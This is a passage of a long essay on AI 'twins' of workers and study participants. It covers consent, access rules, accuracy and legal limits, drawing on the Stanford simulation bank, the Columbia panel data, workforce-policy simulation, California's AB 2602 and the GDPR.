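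A worker with a claim must still prove it. Yu Zehui, a lawyer interviewed by Luo and colleagues, says that many companies won't admit to using a particular employee's data, and that former employees can no longer see the internal systems. The Personal Information Protection Law gives individuals a right to request a copy of their data. It also requires a company that has caused harm to prove it was not at fault, but the worker must first show that the company used the data. Li Yao spends her evenings looking for such evidence, scrolling through advertisements and listening for her own voice.

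### Who keeps the copy

Employers have a reasonable case for keeping some of what a departing worker knows. They paid for the work, and when an experienced person leaves, they lose the reasons behind many decisions. Zhou says he wanted to preserve this knowledge. Companies have long asked departing staff for handover notes, and some skills are little more than such notes. An engineer at a cloud provider in Seattle told Luo and colleagues that his team had put its security checks into skills for reviewing code, and that these held the team's experience rather than one person's.

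Chinese copyright law gives employers some rights over what their employees write at work. An employee who writes something as part of the job normally owns the copyright, but the employer may use the work in its business and has priority for two years. Software made mainly with the employer's resources belongs to the employer. A skill folder can contain both prose and scripts, so different rules might apply to different files in it. The law firm King & Wood Mallesons, in *企业AI Skill法律实务* (2026), asks whether a company can go on editing a departed employee's skill and sell services based on it, and whether the employee can take it away and publish it. Copyright law can settle these questions only for the files. It protects the wording of Ruth's instructions but doesn't stop anyone from describing the same method in other words.

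Chinese scholars have tried to decide what an employer may use according to the type of knowledge involved. Fan thinks that tacit knowledge, the hunches and knacks a person cannot easily explain, belongs in principle to the worker. Chen Bing, also in *China Youth Daily*, would let an employer make reasonable use of tacit knowledge that came mainly from the employer's resources and the worker's core duties. He would require consent and fair payment for the use of knowledge that reflects the worker's own character and creativity. Chen's distinction is attractive but hard to apply, because the same habit can come from both the job and the person. Ruth checks payment terms with Piet partly because the job requires care and partly because of her own character.

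Yang Chen (2026), a legal scholar who calls the practice "employee distillation and cloning", argues that existing protections for workers are mostly ineffective against it. One of them is the rule in trade secret law that workers may take their general skill and experience to the next job. This rule was very valuable when a worker's skill could only be in one place, but it does not stop an employer from keeping a copy after the worker leaves.

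The workers' objection is partly about money. Deng Xiaoxian, a product manager with a law degree, told Hou (2026), in *AI clones spark debate on workplace ethics*, that it was unfair to keep people "working for a company forever without compensation". Within days of colleague.skill's success, she released anti-distillation.skill, which rewrites a document so that it looks professional but reveals very little. When Hou's newspaper tried it on advice to open a feature article with a character in a specific scene, the program turned this into advice that an opening can take different forms depending on the effect the writer wants.

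Cullen and Li (2025) found the same instinct in a large online experiment with full-time workers in the United States. People who learned that workplace data could train an AI to replicate their expertise held some of it back. The workers preferred that each person own their data. In Cullen and Li's economic model, this ends the withholding but can leave all workers worse off. Suppose the wholesaler needs the records of only one of its 400 clerks to build a copy that handles most invoices. If Ruth asks for a year's pay, it can approach other clerks until one sells cheaply. It can then offer worse terms to all 400, including those who refused. A union bargaining for everyone could set a price that covers everyone's loss, which individual owners have no reason to do.

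Wang proposes "data dividends", which would give workers a share of the value of the skills that companies extract from them. One worker's share is hard to measure once her habits are mixed with everyone else's in a model. When a model copies one named worker, it is at least clear whom to pay.

Payment would not resolve the objection to a copy that keeps answering under a worker's name. A copy stays as it was when it was made. If the wholesaler changes its payment rules and nobody updates the files, the copy will give new clerks bad advice under Ruth's name, and Ruth herself may work for a competitor by then.

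### Twins that candidates send and twins that employers buy

Job seekers can also make copies of themselves. *Your next job candidate might send an AI twin* (Stoller, October 2026) described TwinCafe, a platform launched by Ashutosh Garg, chief executive of the recruitment software company Eightfold AI. Candidates upload a résumé, a LinkedIn profile and work samples, and get a link to a digital version of themselves that a recruiter can question about a career break or an old job.

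With TwinCafe, the person copied chooses the records and decides who gets the link, which is far better than having one's voice used in an advertisement without one's knowledge. TwinCafe builds its twins from résumés rather than activity logs, so they can describe what candidates say they did but have little information about how they work. Garg hopes that recruiters will spend less of the interview checking facts. But a twin made from a résumé can only repeat the résumé's errors in more detail, and it may invent others.

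Workers may also come under pressure to have a twin. Garg imagines recruiters' agents questioning every applicant's twin. Once that is normal, an applicant without a twin may never reach a human interviewer. Applicants should be able to see what their twins answered, since a recruiter may reject an applicant over something only the twin said.

Garg also co-founded Viven, which sells employers AI twins of their current staff. Each twin draws on an employee's emails, chats and documents to answer colleagues' questions when the employee is busy or away. Viven says that it limits what each colleague can learn and lets employees see what others have asked their twins. These controls are useful during employment, but they don't protect someone who has left unless that person's contract says when the employer must stop using the twin and who deletes it.

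### Testing California's AB 2602

Daryl Plummer, an analyst at the research company Gartner, predicted to SHRM, an association of human resources professionals, that within three years 70 per cent of new employment contracts would have clauses on AI versions of employees. California already limits one kind of clause through AB 2602, in force since January 2025. Actors' fears of digital doubles led to the law, but it covers contracts for any personal or professional services.

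The law makes a clause unenforceable for new performances by a digital replica if three conditions all hold. The clause must allow a replica of the person's voice or likeness to do work the person would otherwise have done in person. It must lack a reasonably specific description of the intended uses. And the person must have had neither a lawyer who negotiated the replica rights, with the terms clearly set out in a signed document, nor a union whose agreement expressly covers replicas.

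A contract might let an employer use "all recordings and records of the employee's work in any AI system, forever". If Li Yao had signed it in California without a lawyer or union, her employer could probably not rely on that clause to make new voice-overs with her clone, because it names no particular use and the clone does the work she used to do at a microphone.

Suppose Lena, the project manager in Meta's California office, signs the same contract and her employer makes a text twin that follows up with suppliers as she would. AB 2602 defines a digital replica as a highly realistic electronic representation that people can readily identify as someone's voice or visual likeness, embodied in a recording, image or transmission. Lena's twin has neither voice nor face, so it doesn't meet the definition, even if the suppliers are certain that they are dealing with Lena. If the employer adds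 an avatar with her face, the law may apply to the avatar, but the employer can remove it and keep the twin.

Adding "way of working" to the definition would not be enough, because AB 2602 only voids a contract clause that gives permission. Voiding the clause matters for a voice because California law separately requires consent to use someone's voice in advertising. An employer generally needs no such consent to imitate how Lena runs a project, so it would lose little if a court struck out the clause. The legislature would first have to require consent for the copy, and then require that consent to specify which records and tasks it covers, who may question the copy, whether the copy may write in her name, and what happens to it when she leaves.

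Such a rule would also need to exempt handover notes, or Lena's successor could not lawfully read her checklist. The two files in colleague.skill suggest a workable boundary. An employer could keep the work file if it removed her name, but would need her agreement to use the behaviour file or to present anything as Lena. This would stop a copy from speaking for her without her consent. It would do little to strengthen her bargaining position, because the work file contains most of what her employer would pay for.

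## Stanford's bank of 1,000 simulated people and its rules on consent and access

Li Yao's employer cloned her voice without asking, but Stanford University researchers got consent from each of the 1,052 Americans whose behavioural twins they built in 2024. They also published a plan for who could question the twins. Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) describe the project in *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, a paper they revised and retitled in November 2026. The project started much of the current work on twins of real individuals. In 2025 Peng and colleagues knew of only two such studies, this one and an earlier study of their own panel.

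The Stanford twins are based on interviews rather than activity logs. Each participant talked for about two hours with a voice AI interviewer. It asked 99 scripted questions from the American Voices Project, a large study of American lives, and improvised about 80 more. The questions began with the person's life story and went on to family, politics, race and experiences of arrest. Participants then answered surveys, played economic games for real money and took part in five experiments. Two weeks later they repeated everything except the interview.

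The main twins are made by prompting a model with the person's transcript, without fine-tuning. The project is relevant here mostly for its rules, which a builder could apply equally well to twins made from logs.

### What the 85 per cent measures

The team's best-known result is that the twins were 85 per cent accurate on the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American attitudes. This score is adjusted for how consistently people repeat their own answers. If a participant answers 100 questions and repeats 80 of those answers two weeks later, a twin that matches 68 of the original answers scores 68 divided by 80, or 85 per cent. Brodsky's IBM article *Meet your AI twin* wrongly describes the twins as about as consistent with people's answers as the people themselves.

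The 2026 revision replaced the original model, GPT-4o, with Claude Opus 5.5 and gave these results:

| Basis of the prediction | Matches the person's answer | Divided by 79.5 |
|---|---|---|
| The commonest answer among all participants | 59.3% | 0.75 |
| A few demographic facts | 60.4% | 0.76 |
| The person's other survey answers | 69.3% | 0.87 |
| The interview | 69.4% | 0.87 |
| Interview and survey answers | 72.8% | 0.92 |
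| The same person two weeks later | 79.5% | 1.00 |

A program that gives everyone the most common answer scores 0.75, so the interview adds about ten correct answers per hundred. In the economic games, predicting the average choice for everyone was at least as accurate as any prompted twin.

A score of 1 would not mean a perfect twin either. If Wes says yes to a question nine times out of ten, two of his answers will agree 82 per cent of the time (0.9² + 0.1²). A program that always predicts yes would match him 90 per cent of the time, which is more often than his own answers match each other.

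The revision also suggests that the team collected more than it needed for this task. Deleting a random 80 per cent of each interview lowered accuracy only from 69.4 to 67.1 per cent, and using a bullet-point summary of the interview gave 68.7 per cent. In a 2024 test on 100 people, interviews produced clearly more accurate predictions than survey answers, but in the revision the two are equally accurate. The tests differ, since the earlier one withheld every survey answer in the same category as the question, while the later one withheld only the answers to the questions being asked. Still, a builder who only wants to predict survey answers may not need a recording of someone talking about their childhood, divorce and arrests.

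### What the participants agreed to

The team worked for more than six months on the consent process with Stanford's institutional review board, the committee that approves research on people. The team paid participants $60 for the first round and $30 for the second, plus up to $10 per round depending on how they played the games.

Participants agreed to let the team build models that simulate how they might behave or answer survey questions, and to let other researchers use the models and data for academic purposes only. The team explained that software would replace their names with pseudonyms, but that their personal history or political views might still leak. It also warned them that future models might infer more from the same interview, and promised to tell them about advances that significantly affected their privacy. The promise is sensible because nobody in 2024 could describe the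 risks that models might pose in 2040. To keep it, the team has to hold participants' contact details for as long as the bank exists.

Participants can withdraw at any time, and for 25 years the team will honour requests to remove data "to the best of our ability". Removal is simple for the prompted twins but harder for a Qwen model that the team fine-tuned on many participants' interviews and answers for the 2026 revision. Park and colleagues don't explain what happens to answers that an outside researcher has already saved.

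Some press accounts overstated participants' rights. Brodsky wrote that participants "own their digital copies". The claim probably comes from *AI Agents Simulate 1,052 Individuals’ Personalities with Impressive Accuracy*, an article by Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI). In it, Park compared a twin to genomic data and gave his opinion that it should belong to the person it portrays. According to the paper, Stanford holds all the data, and the paper's account of the consent process doesn't mention ownership. Wes has the right to withdraw, but owning his twin would also let him take it elsewhere, license it to a company or forbid certain questions.

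The same article said that an audit log lets people see what their twins are doing and have complete control over them. The access plan commits the team only to keeping a log and monitoring use, not to showing the log to participants. Without seeing it, Wes wouldn't know what anyone had asked his twin, so he would have little reason to withdraw.

The Decoder reported that the team had made its 1,000 agents available to other scientists through GitHub. The project's GitHub page, *genagents*, offered the software and a sample agent but stated that the full bank was not public.

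### One request to question the twins

The 2024 plan has two tiers of access. Academic researchers who sign a usage agreement can get aggregate results on fixed tasks, such as the surveys and experiments in the study. Researchers who want individual answers to their own questions must go through a review.

Suppose a sociologist wants to ask the twins, "Would you move to another state for a year's free rent?" This isn't one of the fixed tasks, but she can suggest it to the team. If the team adds it, she will get totals for the groups she chooses. To see each twin's reasons, she has to apply for the restricted tier and state her purpose and the possible harm to participants.

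The plan refers to two approvals, one before she requests access and one before she gets it. The Stanford team gives the second. The plan doesn't specify who gives the first, but it may be her own college's ethics board. The plan doesn't give Wes a say in her application or require anyone to tell him about it.

If the team approves, Hannah's program sends her question to Stanford's server, which returns an answer from each twin. She doesn't receive the transcripts. The team logs her use of the system, though the plan doesn't specify what the log records. To be useful in an investigation, the log would need to include every question, every answer and the twin that gave it.

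Wes's twin might reply that he can't move because he is the only farrier in his county and his brother gets out of prison in the spring. The software has replaced Wes's name, but anyone from the county would recognise him, so Hannah could identify him without trying to. The team could use the log to help find out how it happened, but Hannah would still know who he was. The reply also exposes his brother, who never agreed to anything. The interview script includes an invitation to talk about the arrests of relatives and friends.

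The language model playing Wes may also have invented the brother, and Hannah has no transcript to check. The team's worst case is that someone manipulates a twin into making harmful statements and attributes them to the real person. An honest researcher could do similar damage by quoting an invented confession as though Wes had made it.

Aggregate results can also reveal individual answers. About 30 participants are 75 or older, and the study's tables place about 54 in the Mountain states. If age and region are unrelated, only one or two people belong to both groups, so their average is nearly an individual answer. Hannah could also work out one twin's answer by subtraction. If 18 of the 30 oldest twins say yes, and 17 of 29 do when she leaves out the one from the Mountain states, that twin said yes. The plan sets no minimum group size. Adding one would be easy, but the team would also have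 to limit overlapping queries to prevent the subtraction.

Under the revised 2026 arrangements, academic researchers can apply for each participant's de-identified answers to the surveys, games and experiments, along with the demographic table and the twins' answers to the same questions. These data are more detailed than the totals in the original open tier. The interviews and the twins built from them remain unreleased, and the statement on data access doesn't mention the server for new questions. Hannah can therefore check the accuracy figures person by person, but the statement describes no way for her to ask the twins about free rent.

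### A set of twins that anyone can download

A team at Columbia University took a more open approach with its Twin-2K-500 dataset, released in 2025. *From Survey Histories to Interpretable Digital Twins* (Deng, Ye and Candogan, 2026) reports that the dataset contains more than 500 answers from each of 2,058 people. The participants came from Prolific, a website that recruits people for paid studies. Anyone can download the answers, paste one person's into a language model and ask it whatever they like. There is no central server, so no one reviews the questions or logs the replies. Peng and colleagues have since published the results of 19 further studies on the same panel, with codes that link each person's new answers to the old ones.

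The researchers withhold participants' Prolific IDs to protect their privacy, which keeps strangers from contacting them through the site. But each record still includes 14 demographic facts, such as age, region, religion, income and household size. If each had only four possible values, there would be 4¹⁴ or about 268 million combinations, roughly one for every adult in the United States. Many people share the common combinations, though, and an attacker would need to know the same facts from another source. A former wife would know most of them, and if she found Wes's record, she could read his scores on tests of personality and cognitive ability.

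Multiple-choice answers are still much safer to publish than interviews, because they don't include personal details such as a brother in prison. The greater difference is that Stanford can switch off a twin on its own server if someone changes their mind, whereas Columbia can delete the record only from its own copy, not from copies people have already downloaded.

In return, open data let outsiders find things that the original team may have missed. Deng and colleagues used Twin-2K-500 to predict whether people would buy certain products. Their method picked out seven relevant survey questions, about spending restraint and a taste for distinctive brands. A small model given only the answers to those questions, and rules for using them, was right 62 per cent of the time in one round of the survey, compared with 57 per cent when it was given the full set of earlier answers. The test covered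 only 30 people and 20 products, but a similar gain appeared when the same people answered again. A company that wants to predict purchases might therefore have no good reason to keep the other 490 or so answers.

Because the Prolific IDs are withheld, outsiders can ask the twins new questions, but only the Columbia team can ask the same people and compare the answers. Stanford's restrictions are a bigger problem because outsiders cannot rerun the interview twins without the interviews. Outside checks are particularly valuable here because Park and two of his co-authors have founded a company that sells simulations of people, and a fourth author holds shares in it. They disclose this and point out that they designed the study and collected the data before the company existed.

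The team could reasonably publish the survey answers once it has made the demographic details less specific, for example by giving ages in ten-year bands and leaving out household size. The interviews are better kept on a server where outsiders can send questions and analysis code. This is slower than publishing them. It also leaves the server's owner in charge, so people from outside the project should help decide who gets access.

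### Whether a twin counts as a human subject

American research ethics rules come mainly from a federal regulation called the Common Rule. It protects a living person if a researcher gets information by interacting with them, or if the researcher "obtains, uses, studies, analyzes, or generates" identifiable private information about them. Hannah doesn't interact with Wes when she questions his twin, so she needs ethics review only if the second condition applies.

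The word "generates" seems to cover a computed answer. That answer is identifiable if Hannah could readily work out who Wes is. Federal guidance from 2008 lets researchers treat coded data from an earlier project as outside the rule if they cannot readily identify anyone, for instance because the key holder has agreed never to release the key. The guidance would probably cover a table of coded survey answers, but it fits an open conversation with a twin poorly, since one reply about a farrier and his brother could identify Wes without any key.

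It is also debatable whether a forecast is private information. The transcript of Wes's interview qualifies, because he gave the interview for a limited purpose and could expect the team not to publish it. An ethics board would do better to treat the twin's answer about free rent as his too, although it could conclude that the answer is only a model's guess, since Wes never told anyone what he thinks about the subject. Hannah wants the answer because it is supposed to be informative about Wes, and other people may believe it.

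Research that uses only publicly available information is exempt. A student who questions twins made from Twin-2K-500 may therefore need no ethics review, although that dataset's participants have less control over their twins than Stanford's do. The rule also protects only living people. Stanford's oldest participant was 84, and the promise to remove data runs for 25 years, so the bank will eventually include many twins of dead people.

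The same rule allows broad consent to studies not yet planned. The person must get a general description of the kinds of research, and that description must lead a reasonable person to expect the later study. Whether or not Stanford used this formal route, a question about moving house fits what its participants agreed to. Asking whether Wes would report his brother to the police also fits the wording of the consent, but he may well not have expected it. Using his twin to sell him a mortgage would clearly fall outside the consent.

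In an ordinary survey, Wes could skip the question about his brother, and the AI interviewer was told not to press anyone who refused a topic for privacy reasons. But a person's simulated twin will answer questions on topics that the person declined to discuss. The bank could record each person's refusals and block those topics, although the gaps might bias the results if people with something to hide refuse more often.

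The Common Rule also bars ethics boards from considering the long-range effects of applying knowledge gained from a study, such as effects on public policy. If a state cut its housing aid because the twins seemed willing to move, and people lost their homes, the board would not count that harm as a risk of Hannah's study.

Surveys offer little guidance on what people would agree to. The closest large one concerns biobanks, which store blood and tissue for future research. In 2017 Sanderson and colleagues asked 13,000 patients of American health systems about one of three hypothetical arrangements, ranging from detailed choices with controlled sharing to broad consent with open sharing. About two thirds were willing to take part, with no clear difference between the arrangements. But only 16 per cent of those invited responded, and a simulation, unlike a blood sample, can be used to predict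 how a person would vote. The workers in Cullen and Li's experiment were warier of being copied.

### The method as a business

Simile, the company that Park and his colleagues founded, raised $100 million in February 2026, according to Latham & Watkins (2026), the law firm that advised it. Dina (2026), in *Simile raises $200M to survey AI ‘twins’ of real consumers*, reported that the company raised a further $200 million in July at a valuation of $2 billion. Simile's customers question simulated consumers instead of doing ordinary market research. The Chinese business site Huxiu reports in *AI模拟赛道升温* (2026) that Simile built 400,000 twins for the American pharmacy chain CVS to help get patients to take their medicines as prescribed.

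Park and colleagues state that nobody has used or will use the Stanford interviews, or the twins built from them, commercially. This keeps the promise to participants, but that promise covers only their data, not the method their data helped test. The code for the interviewer and the twins is public, so any company can use it, and participants have no claim on what the company earns from it.

Stanford's rules don't bind others who use its method either. The Common Rule mainly covers research that federal agencies conduct or pay for. The Stanford study listed only companies and a university institute as funders, but the university reviewed it anyway. A company that funds its own work usually doesn't need an ethics board, a 25-year withdrawal period or an audit log. Its obligations to the people it simulates come from its contracts with them and from privacy law, including health privacy law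 if it uses a pharmacy's prescription records.

Park and colleagues suggest that logs of everyday computer use, collected with consent, might improve the simulated people where interviews failed, as in the economic games. A log of Wes's computer would include emails from his brother, whom Wes could choose not to mention in an interview.

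## Testing workplace policies on simulated employees

Employers already hold many of the computer logs that Park and colleagues would like to try using. In May, Vaid and Whillans (2026) proposed in *Toward an AI-Powered Computational Testbed for Workforce Policy* that companies use such records to forecast how their staff will react to a change. Their platform would run behavioural twins of consenting employees, called "dynamic employee agents", through simulated workdays. Before trying a policy on staff, managers could try it on the twins, which is called a simulated intervention.

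### From personnel records to a forecast

Suppose the wholesaler wants to merge its two accounts offices and give the clerks an AI tool that reads invoices. It could introduce the tool first, merge the offices first, or do both at once. Of the 400 clerks, 240, including Ruth, agree to let the wholesaler model them.

The personnel system supplies Ruth's role, team and manager. Questionnaires measure how engaged she is at work, how far she trusts her team and whether she feels safe speaking up. The builder prompts a language model with a description of someone in Ruth's position, then adds Ruth's questionnaire scores, which shift the predictions from what a typical clerk would do towards what Ruth would do.

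Ruth's activity log can then shape her twin's day. If her calendar in Microsoft Teams shows a morning of back-to-back meetings, her twin also has back-to-back meetings that morning. A company that doesn't want to use this data can have the language model invent the meetings and the workload. Twins from the same team can interact more often than twins from different teams.

The planned change happens as an event in these simulated days. For example, Ruth's twin gets the invoice tool on a Monday, and the simulation runs for several weeks. Managers can give the twins questionnaires along the way or interview them about their reasons. The managers can then return to the same Monday and try the merger instead. A real company can't do this, because each clerk can go through the change only once.

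Vaid and Whillans would use the platform to discard bad plans and still run real pilots of the rest. They mention having built and validated such a platform but report no results. To test one, they would check that the twins' psychological states match those of real staff in their average level, how much they vary within a person, how they move together and how gradually they change. The twins should also reproduce the known effects of past changes. For instance, the wholesaler could build twins from records that predate an earlier change of shifts and compare their forecast with what happened.

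### Consent, query logs and outside audit

Vaid and Whillans think testing a policy on replicas of real employees is closer to experimenting on the employees than to ordinary modelling. They therefore want informed consent at enrolment, again whenever the company asks a substantially new question, and periodically as people change. If Ruth agreed to a test of the invoice tool, the company would have to ask her again before it simulated the merger. In Europe, even repeated consent would be doubtful because she depends on her employer.

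The company should log every query and open the system to outside auditors, so that if a manager asks Ruth's twin whether she would resign over the merger, an auditor can find the question. As with Stanford's bank of simulated people, a log protects Ruth only if someone independent reads it. Vaid and Whillans also want the software itself to block the use of the platform's output in performance reviews and disciplinary decisions, because a written policy is easier to ignore.

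That separation is hard to maintain when leaders can question the simulated workforce "at will". A manager who has asked Ruth's twin about her loyalty will remember the answer at Ruth's next review, even if the software never sends it there. A stricter design would return only group results to managers as well.

A contract should also prohibit merging the platform's data with other data, because a twin labelled "clerk 212" still has a role, a team and a manager, which are often enough to match it to a personnel file. But a contract normally binds only those who sign it. If the parties are the wholesaler and its software supplier, neither may have much reason to enforce the ban, so Ruth or her union would need a right to do so.

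Before a restructuring, affected staff should receive a forecast of its psychological effects, grouped by role, team and "vulnerability profile". Ruth might learn that the platform predicts clerks in her office will lose trust in management. Her colleagues could use the forecast in bargaining, so an employer might prefer not to produce it unless the law required it. The groups would need a minimum size, or a forecast for "clerks at risk of burnout" could describe Ruth alone.

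Vaid and Whillans want regulators involved too. Vendors would have to test their platforms on data the model had never seen, then publish their methods, performance and known failures, much as researchers register clinical trials.

### When only volunteers have twins

Employees who agree to be modelled may be more open to new experiences, more trusting of management or more secure in their jobs than those who refuse. Vaid and Whillans warn that policies designed around volunteers might therefore not work as intended for everyone else.

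Suppose that 70 per cent of the wholesaler's 240 volunteers would accept the merger, but only 30 per cent of the 160 clerks who refused to take part. Perfect twins of the volunteers would forecast 70 per cent acceptance. The true figure for the whole staff would be

0.6 × 70 + 0.4 × 30 = 54 per cent

More accurate twins cannot close this gap, because the missing information is about people who have no twins. Reweighting the volunteers by age and role helps only if age and role explain how volunteers differ from other employees. They may also differ in their trust in management, which personnel files don't record. Vaid and Whillans would require developers to show that their results apply beyond the volunteers and to disclose who the simulation doesn't cover.

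An employer might fill the gap left by Piet, who refused, by building a twin of him from his job details and the answers of similar colleagues, but this would disregard his refusal. *Cognitive Digital Twins* (Bonagiri, Sepúlveda-Arias and colleagues, 2026) calls a model made without the person's knowledge or meaningful consent a shadow twin. An anonymous survey of all 400 clerks would be a fairer way to check the forecast.

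### How well twins match their originals

The largest direct test of survey-based twins gave poor results. *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (Peng, Gui and colleagues, 2025), the latest version of their mega-study, reports 19 preregistered studies, for which the researchers recorded the planned outcomes in advance. People from the Columbia panel and their twins answered the same new questions. The 164 outcomes included willingness to share an article and the likelihood of applying for a job.

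The team measured accuracy as 1 minus the average distance, as a share of the scale, between the twin's answer and the person's. It also measured the correlation between twins' and originals' answers across people, which is 1 if the two rise and fall exactly in line and 0 if there is no such relationship.

| Basis of the answers | Accuracy | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Random answers | 0.629 | 0.00 |
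| The model, told nothing about the person | 0.734 | 0.08 |
| 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.15 |
| The person's answers to over 500 questions | 0.748 | 0.20 |

The 500 answers improved the correlation, but accuracy was no better than with demographic facts alone. The two measures can diverge because twins' answers can rank people in the right order even when each answer is wrong. If Ruth would rate her lack of control at 2 out of 7 and Piet would rate his at 4, twins that answer 3 and 5 preserve the order, but each is off by one point.

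Peng and colleagues name five distortions in digital twins. The first is insufficient individuation, which means that twins resemble one another too much. Their answers varied less than people's on 154 of the 164 outcomes. The second is stereotyping, which means that twins rely on demographics. The full twins' answers were closer to those of the demographic versions than to those of the real people. The third is representation bias, as twins were more accurate for people with more education, higher incomes and moderate politics. The fourth is ideological bias, as twins were more trusting of people and more favourable to technology than the real people were. The fifth is hyper-rationality, as twins were better informed and more logical than the real people.

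The bias towards technology is a particular problem for a platform meant to forecast reactions to AI tools. In one of the studies, twins were more accepting of algorithms in hiring than the people they were modelled on. The same bias might make the wholesaler's simulated clerks more favourable to the invoice tool than the real clerks would be.

The main results came from GPT-4.1, a 2025 model. Other models and settings, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, raised the best correlation only to 0.23. Park and colleagues used a newer model with both interviews and survey answers. This roughly halved seven of the eight distortions they measured, compared with twins built from demographics, but did not reduce hyper-rationality in economic games.

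### Why a weak twin can inform a group forecast

Squaring a correlation gives the share of the variation between people that a straight-line prediction accounts for:

0.20² = 0.04

A twin with a correlation of 0.20 accounts for 4 per cent of the variation between people. The typical error in predicting Ruth's answer shrinks only to 98 per cent (√0.96) of what it would be without the twin. Suppose the twins are used to rank all the clerks by how likely they are to resign, and Ruth's twin is in the upper half. If the scores follow a bell curve, Ruth belongs in that half about 56 times in 100, compared with 50 by chance. That difference is too small to justify denying anyone a promotion.

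The wholesaler could still use the same twins to learn about groups. If it split 400 clerks into a higher-scoring and a lower-scoring half by their twins' scores, the real averages of the halves would differ by about a third of a standard deviation, a common measure of how widely people's answers vary. With 200 clerks in each half, a comparison would usually detect that difference, because individual errors in opposite directions cancel out.

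Averaging the twins' answers does not cancel errors that are in the same direction. In the Columbia studies, the twins' average answer differed from the real average by 0.35 standard deviations, which Peng and colleagues calculate is about as imprecise as asking ten people. For many questions about its own staff, the wholesaler could do as well by asking ten randomly chosen clerks.

A policy test compares two averages, one with the change and one without, so a bias that affects both equally would cancel out. The closest test of this comes from the five experiments in the Stanford project, in which Park and colleagues compared each treatment's effect on the participants with its effect on their twins. The simulated and real effects had a correlation of 0.92, but the simulated effects were typically 4.9 times as large. If the wholesaler's twins exaggerated effects to the same degree, a forecast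 fall in trust of half a standard deviation might correspond to a real fall of only a tenth of a standard deviation. Detecting an effect 4.9 times smaller takes about 24 times as many people, so a pilot planned around the forecast would be far too small.

With only five experiments, the data are compatible with a true correlation anywhere from about 0.2 to 0.99. Twins built from a short paragraph that people wrote about themselves also ranked the effects well, with a correlation above 0.9. However, in the one experiment that had no clear effect on the real participants, those twins showed an effect, while the twins built from interviews did not. Rich personal data might help to avoid false positives even if it isn't needed to rank policies.

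Familiarity with a scenario also affects how twins respond. In the Columbia studies, twins strongly favoured the default option in a famous published experiment but showed no default effect in a newly designed one. The language model's training data probably included the famous result. A merger of two accounts offices is closer to the new experiment, because the training data is unlikely to include its outcome.

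Kinzinger and Hartmann obtained much better figures from the German household survey. They tested twins of 500 people on 183 held-back questions. The best accuracy was 78.8 per cent, and the best correlation, from a different model, was 0.59, which accounts for 35 per cent of the variation. A twin with that correlation would be useful for market research, but it would put a clerk such as Ruth in the wrong half about three times in ten.

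They think the German survey holds more information about what distinguishes people. The choice of questions probably also helped. They held back a random fifth of the survey's standard questions, so a twin could answer a question about housing after reading the person's other answers about housing, whereas the Columbia twins faced new topics and materials. The German test doesn't measure how people respond to a change.

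All of these twins came from what people told researchers, and twins trained on activity logs may behave differently. A twin trained on Ruth's log might predict whether she will open the invoice tool better than one built from any questionnaire, and in the Stanford phone study, training on the individual helped to predict routine actions. But the log may contain little about whether she trusts her manager, and a log from before the merger cannot show how she reacts to it. To find out how well such twins forecast responses to a policy, someone would have to build them from logs, forecast how staff will respond to a real policy and then measure what the staff did.

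### Rehearsing pressure on a twin

Suppose the wholesaler wants Ruth to accept a transfer at lower pay. Her manager tests a hundred versions of the request on her twin. One appeals to her loyalty, another mentions that Piet has already agreed, and a third arrives late on a Friday. The manager then sends Ruth the version the twin accepts most readily. She sees a friendly message and doesn't know that the other versions were tested.

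This can work even if the twin is inaccurate. Suppose, for illustration, that its ratings of the messages correlate at only 0.20 with their real effect on Ruth. The top-rated of a hundred random messages would then, on average, be about half a standard deviation more effective than one picked at random. A twin far too inaccurate to justify a decision about Ruth could therefore still help someone pressure her, because a manipulator only has to improve the odds of success.

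It is uncertain whether tailoring messages to their recipients makes a language model much more persuasive. In 2024, Matz and colleagues found that messages ChatGPT matched to people's psychological traits were more persuasive than unmatched ones. The same year, Hackenburg and Margetts found no clear advantage for political messages that GPT-4 tailored to people's demographics and politics. Neither team tested messages on twins of the people who later received them.

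Bonagiri and colleagues argue that regulation should not wait for proof of accuracy. An employer might simulate whether someone will resign, burn out or join a union, and a more accurate model could do more harm if misused. They would therefore treat the capacity to intervene in someone's choices as in itself a reason to regulate. They also point out that most rules apply to collecting data, making decisions or taking actions, while the harm may begin when a manager starts to believe the simulation.

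The same ability has good uses. In one hypothetical case, a clinic tests possible treatments on a model of Diego, a patient with depression, to avoid a message that might deepen his shame. But if Diego objects to involving his family and the model predicts that involving them would help him, his therapist may treat the objection as a symptom. Based on the Columbia figures, the clinic would do better to believe Diego than the model's prediction.

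For high-risk systems, Bonagiri and colleagues propose separate permissions for collecting data, modelling a person's mind, simulating them, intervening, acting in their name, sharing with third parties and reusing the data. Technical controls would restrict each model to its agreed purpose, and outside reviewers would examine risky simulations. People could challenge a model without proving how it was wrong, and could have an outdated one retired.

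At work, the same employer would request each of those separate permissions, and every request would be equally hard to refuse. The controls also depend on the operator's cooperation, and Bonagiri and colleagues concede that safeguards inside a product cannot stop outsiders from building shadow twins. A ban on secretly rehearsing messages on someone's twin to win that person's agreement would cover both cases. It would be difficult to enforce because a rehearsed message may look like any other. A manager may also reasonably ask a colleague how Ruth is likely to take bad news, so the ban would have to distinguish avoiding needless distress from finding her weak points.

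### Purpose limitation and the research provisions

Under the GDPR, promising to publish only averages doesn't remove the need to justify using Ruth's records. The wholesaler kept her calendar to arrange meetings. Simulating her reaction to a merger has little connection with that purpose and could affect her job, so it would probably fail the compatibility test. Using a twin built for group forecasts to choose whom to dismiss would be a further change of purpose and even harder to defend.

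The GDPR's allowance for research and statistics might help the wholesaler, but under the recitals nobody may use statistical results, or the personal data behind them, to support decisions about a particular person. Article 89 also requires researchers to work without identifying people where that would achieve the same purpose. If short descriptions of typical clerks could be used to rank the three plans as well as individual twins could, the wholesaler would struggle to justify the twins under that article.

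It is unclear whether a company's private test would count as research. According to Wyber's *What Counts as Scientific Research?* (2026), the European Commission's proposed Article 4(38) would give the GDPR its first definition of scientific research. Member states removed what EDRi, a network of digital rights groups, describes in *The Digital Omnibus* as an attempt to expand the concept, but a definition is still under negotiation. Science Europe argues in its *Position Statement Digital Omnibus* (November 2026) that the definition should depend on the nature and methods of the work, with standards of transparency, openness and independence. A confidential simulation of a restructuring probably could not meet those standards, though a university study with a published protocol could.

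### Article 22 and decisions about one person

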